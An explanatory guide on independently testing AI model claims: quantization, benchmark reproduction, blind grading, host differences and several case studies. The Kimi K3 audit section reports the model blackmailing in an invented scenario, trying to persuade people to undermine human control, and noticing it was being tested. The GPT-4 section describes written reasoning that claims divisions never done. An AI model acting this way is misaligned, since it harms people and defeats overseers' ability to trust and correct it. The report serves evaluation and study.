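A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization rounds the weights. The rounding shifts the scores of the possible next tokens and sometimes changes which token scores highest. Unsloth measured how often the quantized model's most probable token matched the 16-bit model's.

| Copy of Qwen3.8-27B | Text | Same top token as at 16 bits |
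|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | Computer code | 96.7% |
| 4-bit | Chinese | 93.6% |
| 4-bit | Chat | 92.2% |
| 2-bit, 9 GB | Not stated | 82.5% |

The figures Unsloth calls "accuracy" measure how often a copy's top token matches the 16-bit model's, not how often its answers are right. A changed top token can be a mistake, such as "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", or harmless, such as "large" instead of "big". The software also draws tokens at random, so even the 16-bit model doesn't always choose its own top token. So nobody can convert 92% agreement into points lost on a benchmark. Unsloth reports that its 4-bit copies of the previous model, Qwen3.6, did about as well as the 16-bit original on three benchmarks, but it has an interest in that result because it makes the copies.

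Small differences matter more in long answers. With 96.7% agreement, the top token would differ at about 330 points in 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a mistake at any of these points can affect everything after it. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by the Kimi team at Moonshot, describes testing hosts on problems from a mathematics competition that need long answers, because short benchmarks can hide the damage from quantization.

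Results from a 4-bit copy may therefore not apply to the published model. If the copy fails at something, the tester should try some of the failed questions on the 16-bit version, perhaps at a hosting company, before concluding that the published model has the same problem. Kimi K3 is an exception. Moonshot trained it with 4-bit weights from the first stage after pretraining, so it published the 4-bit version.

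### Choosing the software and the settings

Several free programs cover most of the work.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| A desktop runner, such as Unsloth Desktop or LM Studio | Downloads a model and runs it in a chat window, with no programming |
| vLLM | Runs a model on a server and answers many requests at once |
| lm-evaluation-harness, from EleutherAI | Runs ready-made versions of public benchmarks and calculates the scores |
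| Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute | Runs tests that the user designs, including tasks with tools, and saves a log of each answer and its mark |

For Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering, which it does by default, and 0.7 when it answers directly. Two other settings limit which tokens the software can choose. A "top-k" of 20 keeps only the 20 most probable tokens. "Top-p" keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% with reasoning, or 80% without.

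In the invented example of Australia's capital, a temperature of 1 gave Canberra 66.5%, Sydney 24.5% and Melbourne 9%. The first two add up to 91%, so with a top-p of 95% the software can still pick Melbourne. With the settings for direct answers, Canberra and Sydney together pass the 80% cutoff, so the software drops Melbourne and Canberra's chance rises to about 81%. A tester who mixed up the two groups of settings would get different answers from the same weights.

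If the limit on answer length is too low, the software cuts the model off mid-reasoning, and a marking program counts the missing answer as wrong. Qwen suggests allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning for long tasks. When users reported odd benchmark scores for an earlier Kimi model, the Kimi team traced a significant share of them to similar mistakes in the settings.

### Reproducing one published score

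Before asking the model anything new, a tester should repeat a test whose result the developer has published, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score. A large gap between the two scores usually means something is wrong with the setup. This check works even if the model saw the questions in training, because both runs use the same weights.

Qwen reports a score of 89.2% for Qwen3.8-27B on GPQA Diamond. The test has 198 questions, so a single run can score 88.9% (176 right) or 89.4% (177 right) but nothing in between, and the published figure is probably an average of several runs. The standard error of one run is 2.2 points, so a home result between about 85% and 94% is consistent with Qwen's figure. A result of 70% would be a reason to check the template, the settings and the length limit before going further.

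Running the test at home can take a long time. In a forum post, *Qwen 3.8 get stuck in massive 20k–50k token thinking loops on SGLang?*, a user with a 128 GB desktop describes waiting 45 to 80 minutes while the model produced 20,000 to 55,000 tokens of reasoning on a long programming request, or roughly ten tokens a second. At that speed, all 198 GPQA questions would take 55 hours if each used 10,000 tokens. Fifty questions drawn at random would take 14 hours, but the standard error would double to 4.4 points. Unsloth measured about 3,000 tokens a second on data-centre hardware handling 64 requests at once, which would be fast enough to finish the full test in 11 minutes.

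A matching score on multiple-choice questions such as GPQA Diamond doesn't show that everything works. One of the faults in the Kimi K2 case appeared only in conversations that already contained tool calls, and GPQA Diamond never includes any.

### Running new questions

New questions should match the claim being tested. To check whether a model can summarise court judgments, for example, a tester needs judgments published after the model's release, so that it can't have trained on them. The tester should write the right answers and the marking rules before running the model, to avoid the temptation to adjust the rules after seeing its answers.

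Each question needs several runs, each in a fresh conversation. Five runs are enough to show which questions the model gets right reliably and which it gets right by luck. The score should be the average over all runs, not the best run. More runs don't substitute for more questions, because a different model might have done better on another set of 30.

### Grading blind and keeping the logs

Whoever marks the answers should not know which model wrote them, since people tend to give higher marks to the model they expect to win. A helper or a short program can remove the names and shuffle the answers. If another model does the marking, a person should also mark a sample and compare the marks.

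*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) shows why. The audit measured how often K3 stated that it was being tested. Agarwal read 100 transcripts without seeing the automatic grades and found such a statement in every one. One grader model detected it in 93 transcripts and another in only 73. Agarwal attributes the misses to the graders receiving only 6,000 characters of each transcript. The comparison couldn't reveal false alarms, because every transcript contained the statement.

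If you use a closed model as a grader, its provider may also cut off your access. OpenAI revoked the access key Agarwal was using, citing prohibited biological use, after the audit sent it test questions on dangerous biology.

The logs should contain every prompt, the complete answer with any reasoning, the mark, the settings, the commit and the date. Without these details, a reader can't tell a refusal from a fault. In Agarwal's audit, Moonshot's service returned no text for most of the harmless prompts in one refusal test. A program that counted empty answers as refusals would have made K3 look far too cautious, even though a filter had stopped the prompts. Agarwal published the logs, but not K3's individual answers on two knowledge tests, so nobody else can re-mark those answers.

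### A home test with thirty questions

Suppose model A answers 24 of 30 new questions correctly (80%) and model B answers 21 (70%). The 10-point gap is smaller than its standard error, which is 11 points if you treat the scores as separate samples, so it isn't a clear win for A.

Comparing the models question by question doesn't make the result reliable. When only one of two equally good models gets a question right, it is equally likely to be either one, like a coin toss.

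| Only A right | Only B right | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 3 | 51% |
| 9 | 6 | 61% |

The three rows show different ways A could score 24 and B 21. Even the row most favourable to A would turn up a quarter of the time if the models were equal, so the result is no evidence of a difference worth reporting. It doesn't show that the models are equal either, because B could still be clearly worse.

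With the middle row's pattern, a tester would need about 120 questions for a ten-point gap to reach two standard errors, and about 230 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Thirty questions are enough to detect big differences. A result of 27 against 15 would be convincing whichever questions each model got right, because equally good models would produce a split that large less than 1% of the time.

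### Why the same weights behave differently at different hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests companies that host Kimi K2 by sending each one the same 4,000 requests and comparing the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. It calculates an agreement score:

agreement = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Here P is the share of the host's tool calls that came on requests where Moonshot's service also called a tool, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host matched. For vLLM, after the repairs, P was 82.0% and R was 85.2%, giving 83.6%. When the test is repeated on Moonshot's own service, the results match only about 84% of the time, so vLLM's timing of tool calls was as good as anyone could expect. Moonshot treats anything above 80% as acceptable. The table shows some of Moonshot's results for the September version of K2, from 15 November 2025.

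| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls in a valid form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | (the standard) | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | Above 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | Above 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Groq's calls were always valid, but Groq often made them on different requests than Moonshot did. Together was acceptable at deciding when to make a call, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. A user might have blamed the model for either problem.

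The standard in this comparison is Moonshot's own service, which, according to vLLM, includes a component that stops the model from writing calls to tools it hasn't been offered. vLLM had no such component, and 76% of its calls were valid. Five other setups scored between 72% and 73%, which suggests that the weights alone produce roughly this rate and that much of the difference between these setups and Moonshot's service comes from added software.

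Moonshot also sells the service that comes out best, but readers don't have to take its results entirely on trust. It has published half of the requests, and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, part of a free testing program, can replay the test against any host. Andon Labs, a separate tester, also found that Moonshot's service handled tools better, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, the Kimi team still said that differences between its service and other hosts were widespread.

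Settings and filters can change much more than tool calls. In August 2026 Agarwal ran Kimi K3 in two configurations.

| | Moonshot's service | Together's service |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | On | Off |
| Filter in front of the model | Yes | No |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Score on an honesty test (maximum 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 70% | 4% |
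| Attempts to persuade people to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

These gaps are too large to be luck. With 100 runs in each configuration, the difference between 4% and 22% is about four standard errors. The filter produced the empty answers, which explain the 70% refusal rate. The causes of the other gaps are less clear, because the host, the reasoning and the filter all changed at once. A third configuration on Together's service with reasoning on would have separated the effect of reasoning from the effects of the host and the filter.

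The second configuration, with reasoning turned off, is also unusual, because Moonshot AI states in the model card that K3 always reasons before answering. The 22–26% figure is still relevant to people who download the weights, since they can run the model however they like, but it doesn't describe what Moonshot's customers get. Agarwal recommends publishing the whole range, with the configuration behind each figure, rather than one number for K3.

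### Who can afford to test what

Download counts don't show how many people chat with a model. Hugging Face (2026), announcing its summer report, *State of Open Models*, wrote that small models still dominate real-world use. Models with more than 70 billion weights made up only 3% of downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, and most downloads in Hugging Face's history are of models with under a billion. But one of the most popular files, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 1.55 billion downloads in those seven months, turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search and can't hold a conversation. Software can also download the same file repeatedly without anyone choosing it.

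A person with a 24 GB laptop can run the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B, and someone with less memory can choose a smaller model. At ten tokens a second, 30 questions with five runs each would take about two hours if the model answered directly in 500 tokens. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, they would take 42 hours. A test of this size is enough to find an example of a failure, check whether a model refuses a certain kind of question, or see a large difference between two models, but it's too small to show which of two models of similar quality is better.

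A newsroom with a small budget can rent access to bigger models. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models from dozens of providers, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Running 200 questions five times each, at 10,000 tokens per answer, uses 10 million tokens. At the list prices 凤凰网 quotes, that would cost $44 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $500 with the closed Claude Fable 5. The reporter should fix one host in the settings, because OpenRouter can otherwise send different questions to different companies, and should repeat any surprising result at a second host. For most stories, paying an expert to write and mark the questions will cost more than using the models.

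A university laboratory with its own server can run Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits, compare it with the 4-bit copy on thousands of questions, and change one setting at a time. Moonshot's full check of a Kimi installation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Many laboratories would have to rent a machine to run Kimi K3 themselves, because the model needs more than 1.4 TB of memory.

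## What happened when outsiders tested published claims

Published scores often hold up when someone else repeats the test. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its results with the published scores. Chance could explain each difference. The published score was higher for six of the eight models, but always by less than three points.

That comparison covers one test and well-known companies. The five cases below are famous because something went wrong, so they aren't a fair sample of published claims.

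### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small New York company that makes the writing assistant HyperWrite, released the model Reflection 70B. He said he had further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its own reasoning before answering. Davison recounts in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices* that Shumer called it "the world's top open-source model" and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on every benchmark tested. VentureBeat (2024) later explained that it had repeated his scores because it lacked the time and resources to run its own tests, and because most developers had been honest until then.

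Artificial Analysis tested the published weights within two days. According to VentureBeat (2024), the model scored the same as Meta's older Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and well below Llama 3.1 70B. By this measure, Shumer's extra training had made the model worse.

Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave the testers access to a private programming interface. The model behind it did much better, though not as well as he had announced. Artificial Analysis pointed out that it couldn't verify what it was testing. Some users found signs that the interface was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive ran the interface and had supplied training data, denied this.

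The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that new weights appeared and again did significantly worse. This suggests that a bad upload was not the only problem, since corrected files should have matched the private interface. A bad upload was a reasonable explanation at first, because faulty files can make a good model perform poorly, as they did with Kimi K2.

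In October Chaudhary published a long explanation with revised scores, which VentureBeat (2024) set beside the original ones.

| Benchmark | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
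| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.9% |

Chaudhary traced the inflated mathematics scores to a bug in the scoring code, which mishandled replies from an outside service. Some of the other changes may be luck. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a fall of two points is only three problems. The nine-point fall on MATH is too large to be luck, because it would be more than three standard errors even on a version of the test with only 500 problems.

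This time Chaudhary released the weights, the training data and the scoring code, so that others could repeat the tests. Some people still didn't believe him. A Reddit user noted that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted his explanation, and no one can rule that out from the files. Shumer conceded that the model had not reached the scores he first reported.

Testers discredited the announced scores within a weekend because anyone could download the weights. If Shumer had offered only the private interface, they would have found an impressive model that scored somewhat lower than announced, and they would have had no weights to compare it with.

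### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports. Visitors to this public leaderboard type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The score came from a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", whose weights Meta had not released. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, added the version that people could download. That version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

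In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the matchups. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the released one. Meta had labelled the model as experimental, but many users assumed that it was the public release.

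The fall from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates how bad the released model was, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Sonnet 3.7. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released model 15th out of 101 models at the time of its release, by a general index of benchmark scores. Meta's leaderboard score was misleading about the model people could download, but its 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, was only one standard error above the 67% from Epoch's own runs.

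### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer who enters many versions of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the highest score can gain from luck alone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that developers could test unreleased variants there without publishing the results. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March.

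To see how much luck matters, the researchers entered one model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger Aya model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

Arena scores work like chess ratings:

expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

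By this formula, a gap of 17 points means voters would prefer the higher-scoring copy 52% of the time, although the two were identical. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The experiment shows that models can be a few places apart on the leaderboard without differing in quality.

The effect grows with the number of entries. If 27 entries are equally good, the highest score will be, on average, about two standard errors above their true level, or about 22 points when the standard error is 11.

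| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 17 | 52% |
| Best of 27 identical models (calculated above) | 22 | 53% |
| Two versions of the larger Aya model | 38 | 55% |
| Singh and colleagues' simulated gain from choosing the best | 50 or 100 | 57% or 64% |
| The leaderboard's own estimate, for 50 variants | 11 | 52% |

The simulation is the weakest part of the paper. In one place, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing twenty raises it by about 50. These results conflict, because testing more variants can't reduce the gain. Arena (formerly LMArena) objected that the result depends on how much the variants differ in quality, and that Singh and colleagues had chosen the size of that difference arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer who tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes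 each gains about 11 points. It added that this gain disappears as people vote on the released model, and that any lasting improvement must come from a better model.

New votes remove the effect of luck, as Arena says, but only if the developer releases the version that won, and Meta released a different one.

Singh and colleagues also found that closed models received 61.4% of the data from the Arena leaderboard. Developers can use this data to train models that the leaderboard's voters prefer. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this result doesn't carry over to human votes because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

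Another part of the dispute was over which models count as "open". Arena accused the researchers of putting the share of open models at 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open models. The paper counts open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, and the two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's main authors work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies it criticises, while Arena was defending its own leaderboard. In its reply, Arena promised that when a developer has tested more than ten variants at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 people have voted on it.

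### What DeepSeek-V3 cost to train

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost $5.576 million. Willison concluded that a company could now train a leading model for less than $6 million. He noted that Meta had used 11 times as many chip hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

Nobody outside DeepSeek could watch the training, but a standard rule gives a rough check on the hours:

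operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

For each token, every active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 trillion trillion operations

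The stated chip hours come to about 10 billion seconds, so each chip would have done about 327 trillion operations a second. An H800 can do at most about 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, each chip would have had to do 3,270 trillion operations a second, which is impossible.

The same calculation works for other models whose developers have published the inputs. The figures for Apertus, the fully open Swiss model, come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The developers used slightly different Nvidia chips, but the chips all have about the same maximum computing speed.

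| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Chip hours | Operations per chip per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.79 million | 327 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 30.84 million | 328 trillion |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | about 6 million | 292 trillion |

DeepSeek's chips worked at about the same rate as Meta's. Its model needed an eleventh of the chip hours because its mixture-of-experts design uses about an eleventh as many weights for each token (405 ÷ 37 is 10.9). Anyone can see this design in the published files.

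DeepSeek's other figures are consistent with these. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's statement that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.66 million chip hours, or 54 days on the cluster, which fits the company's account of a first training stage of under two months. The remaining 0.12 million hours went to later stages. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own general formulas to predict 2.5 million chip hours, close to the stated number. But it predicted a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

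Outsiders can verify some of the inputs better than others.

| Input | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|
| 37 billion active weights | The exact number, by counting them in the published files |
| 14.8 trillion tokens | Very little, because DeepSeek didn't publish the training data |
| 2.788 million chip hours | Only that the number is plausible for this many tokens |
| $2 per chip hour | Whether it resembles what companies charge to rent such chips |

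The check can't catch every false claim. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and twice as many hours as it reported, the speed per chip would come out the same. The calculation shows that the stated hours are possible and ordinary, but it doesn't prove they are true.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also covers only the final training run. In *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3*, the consulting firm Creative Strategies points out that DeepSeek never claimed anything more, and that investors wrongly compared the figure with the much broader costs that American companies quote. The figure leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments, salaries and data collection. The firm quotes an estimate that staff alone account for 29–49% of the full cost of developing a leading model. DeepSeek's figure is therefore a fair estimate of what it would cost to rent chips and repeat the run if you already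 knew exactly what to do, but not of what a newcomer would have to spend to get that far.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that it was getting worse, and a paper by three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered. One test asked whether a number was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeats these figures. In Fortune, Confino (2023) reported a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem".

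Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that all 500 numbers in the data were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would have scored zero. They also tested the models on 500 composite numbers, as they describe in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the June version looked far better on this test. They concluded that both versions were about equally bad at the task but tended to guess different answers.

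The March version's written reasoning had made it look competent. For the number 19,997, it listed every possible divisor up to 139 and then wrote that none of them divided it evenly, without doing any of the divisions.

Chen and colleagues revised their paper to test GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composites. On this set, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a much smaller drop than the paper first reported. The June version of GPT-4 labeled 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it got nearly all the composites right but only 2.4% of the primes.

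The March version's 84% doesn't by itself show real skill, because an easy shortcut gives almost the same result. Any number in the test's range that ends in an even digit or a 5 is composite. The researchers drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these end that way. Someone who called numbers with those endings composite and all the rest prime would get all the primes right and 67% of the composites, for an average of about 84%.

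This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the logic mostly sound. But their revised test can't distinguish the shortcut from real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor made that possible by leaving out every composite with a divisor below 30, and the March version did badly on the remaining numbers.

The model's answers had still become much shorter between March and June. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it wrote 638 characters on average in March and about four in June, little more than "Yes" or "No". Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour rather than in capability. Either way, a company whose software relied on the longer answers would have had a problem.

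Chen and colleagues had published their questions and the models' answers, which let others find the fault within weeks, but news outlets reported the original claim before it was corrected.

### AISLE's test of the flaws that Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, and offered it only to selected organisations. The company said the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD that could give an attacker full control of a machine. Restricting access gives defenders much less extra time if anyone can already find such flaws with a model that is free to download.

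AISLE, a security company, tested this with the flaws Anthropic had described. Its founder, Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company cut out the part of FreeBSD that contained the main flaw and asked eight cheap models to assess it for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion weights for each token. Six of the eight were open-weight models, and one of those, DeepSeek R1, is large, with 671 billion weights in total.

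The models did worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Only gpt-oss-120b identified the whole problem, and Kimi K2 identified most of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, but it rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

Critics objected to how AISLE set up the test. Mythos had searched whole programs for flaws, while AISLE's models received only the function that mattered. Finding a flaw among thousands of functions is a different task from recognising it in a function already picked out. AISLE also gave the models hints, telling them which data came from an outsider and, for the OpenBSD flaw, which kind of calculation to think about.

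Mythos had also written a working attack, whereas AISLE's models only described how an attack might work, and nobody tested their ideas. AISLE sells a system that competes with Mythos, so it benefits if people believe the model itself matters little.

Fort concedes much of this in his post. He calls the results an upper limit on what the same models would do in a search without help, and says they don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. AISLE also published the full transcripts, so readers can see the hints.

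### Flagging code that had been repaired

Within two days, a reader named Chase Brower found another problem by giving gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a flaw.

AISLE's test had the same fault as the original primes test, because the correct answer was always the same. AISLE gave every model flawed code, so a program that always printed "vulnerable" would also have scored eight out of eight. Four of the eight models passed a separate AISLE test with harmless code that looks dangerous, but a program that always printed "safe" would have passed it too.

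AISLE responded by running the flawed and the repaired function through its models three times each. Six models completed every run.

| Model | Flagged the flawed code | Flagged the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
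| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

How much an alarm tells you depends on both columns:

odds of a flaw after an alarm = odds before × (share of flawed code flagged ÷ share of sound code flagged)

The totals give a multiplier of 1 ÷ (12/18), or 1.5. If you thought a function had a 50% chance of being flawed, an alarm would raise that to 60%. For the last three models in the table the multiplier is 1, so an alarm wouldn't change your estimate.

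Most functions in real software have no flaws. Suppose one in 1,000 does. The models would flag that one, but they would also flag two-thirds of the other 999, or 666 functions. Someone would have to check 667 alarms to find a single flaw. An alarm would raise the chance that a function is flawed from 0.1% to about 0.15%.

This is the effect of the base rate, the share of functions that have a flaw. When flaws are rare, even a tool that seldom raises false alarms will produce more false alarms than true ones.

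| Share of sound functions flagged | False alarms among 999 | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 666 | 0.15% |
| 10% | 100 | 1% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% |

The figure of 666 is an illustration rather than a forecast. All 36 runs used two versions of a single function. The repaired version differs from the flawed one only by an added check, so it is unusually hard to recognize as sound. The models might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary functions. As Fort suggests, the prompt may also have encouraged them to find something wrong.

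The runs also don't establish that gpt-oss-120b is reliable. A model that wrongly flagged the repaired code 60% of the time would still get three clean runs in a row about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Running an unreliable model again doesn't necessarily help. Three of the models made the same mistake ten times in a row, which would be unlikely if false alarms came at random. The most common false argument was that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative number, which the code doesn't allow.

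### AISLE's reply

Fort says the false alarms support his main argument, that the system around a model matters more than the model. In AISLE's product, other software and further checks filter the alarms before a person sees them. He compares cheap models to a thousand adequate detectives who can search everywhere, while one brilliant detective has to guess where to look. The comparison works only if the filter is good, since models that wrongly flag two-thirds of safe code would be useless without one.

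In *System Over Model*, AISLE also answered the objection about isolated code by describing a tool that scans code without anyone choosing the function first. It found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests with models as small as gpt-oss-20b, and AISLE released the tool for others to try. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run cast doubt on that result. AISLE's follow-up is stronger evidence than its first test, but users may need to run the tool several times and read its output carefully.

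Later in 2026, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* pointed to the public record of flaws confirmed by the makers of the affected software. By Fort's count, AISLE had found more than 200. In the April 2026 release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, the makers credited AISLE with finding five flaws and Anthropic with finding one of the same five. Fort also notes that Mythos raises false alarms. In a scan of the widely used program curl, it reported five flaws as confirmed, but one was a minor security flaw, one was an ordinary bug and three were not flaws. Fort doesn't claim that AISLE matches Mythos at building attacks.

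This record is better evidence than AISLE's own tests, because outsiders with no stake in the company's sales confirmed each flaw. But it leaves out the false alarms that AISLE's filters and staff discarded. It also reflects the company's whole system, which uses a range of models, so it can't show how well a small open-weight model would do for someone who just downloaded it and asked it to find flaws.

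## How claims about risk are tested

In its first test of small models, AISLE checked only whether they could recognise a flaw in code that someone had already selected. The broader claim that a model could help attackers combines at least five questions, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Question | What it concerns | A test that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task? | Capability | Tasks with a checkable result, with safeguards off and a good harness |
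| Will it do the task when someone asks, or even when nobody does? | Propensity | Many plain requests or invented scenarios, and a count of how often the model goes along |
| Do its protections hold against someone who wants to get past them? | Safeguards | Skilled testers who try to get past them, on modified copies too if the weights are public |
| Do real people do better with it? | Uplift | A trial in which chance decides who may use the model |
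| How much does its release add to what people already have? | Marginal risk | The same tests on the models and tools that are already available |

A model's uplift and marginal risk can differ. Suppose that of 1,000 people attempting a harmful task, 20 would succeed with a search engine, 30 with AI models already available, and 33 with a new model. The new model's uplift over a search engine is 13 people, or 65%, but its marginal risk over existing models is three people, or 10%. A critic could quote the 65% and the developer the 10%, and both figures would be correct.

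### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 23 July. The news site Forkast reported that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, so the results were public four days before anyone could download the model.

The institutes used the simulated company network on which GLM-5.2 had stalled, which has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack. They gave each model a foothold in the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They also ran ExploitBench, a public test with 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In its hardest stage, the model must make the browser run any code the attacker likes.

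| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Flaws for which the model could run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly behind the leading closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

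The single complete break-in raised K3's average. The other nine attempts reached about step 15. One success shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can try again. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65%.

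The score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because if K3 could fully exploit 7% of such flaws, it would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20. Newer models soon did better on a related task. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the code but had not yet sent them to users. The fixes gave the model a strong hint about where each flaw was, so this result doesn't show that it could find the flaws without help.

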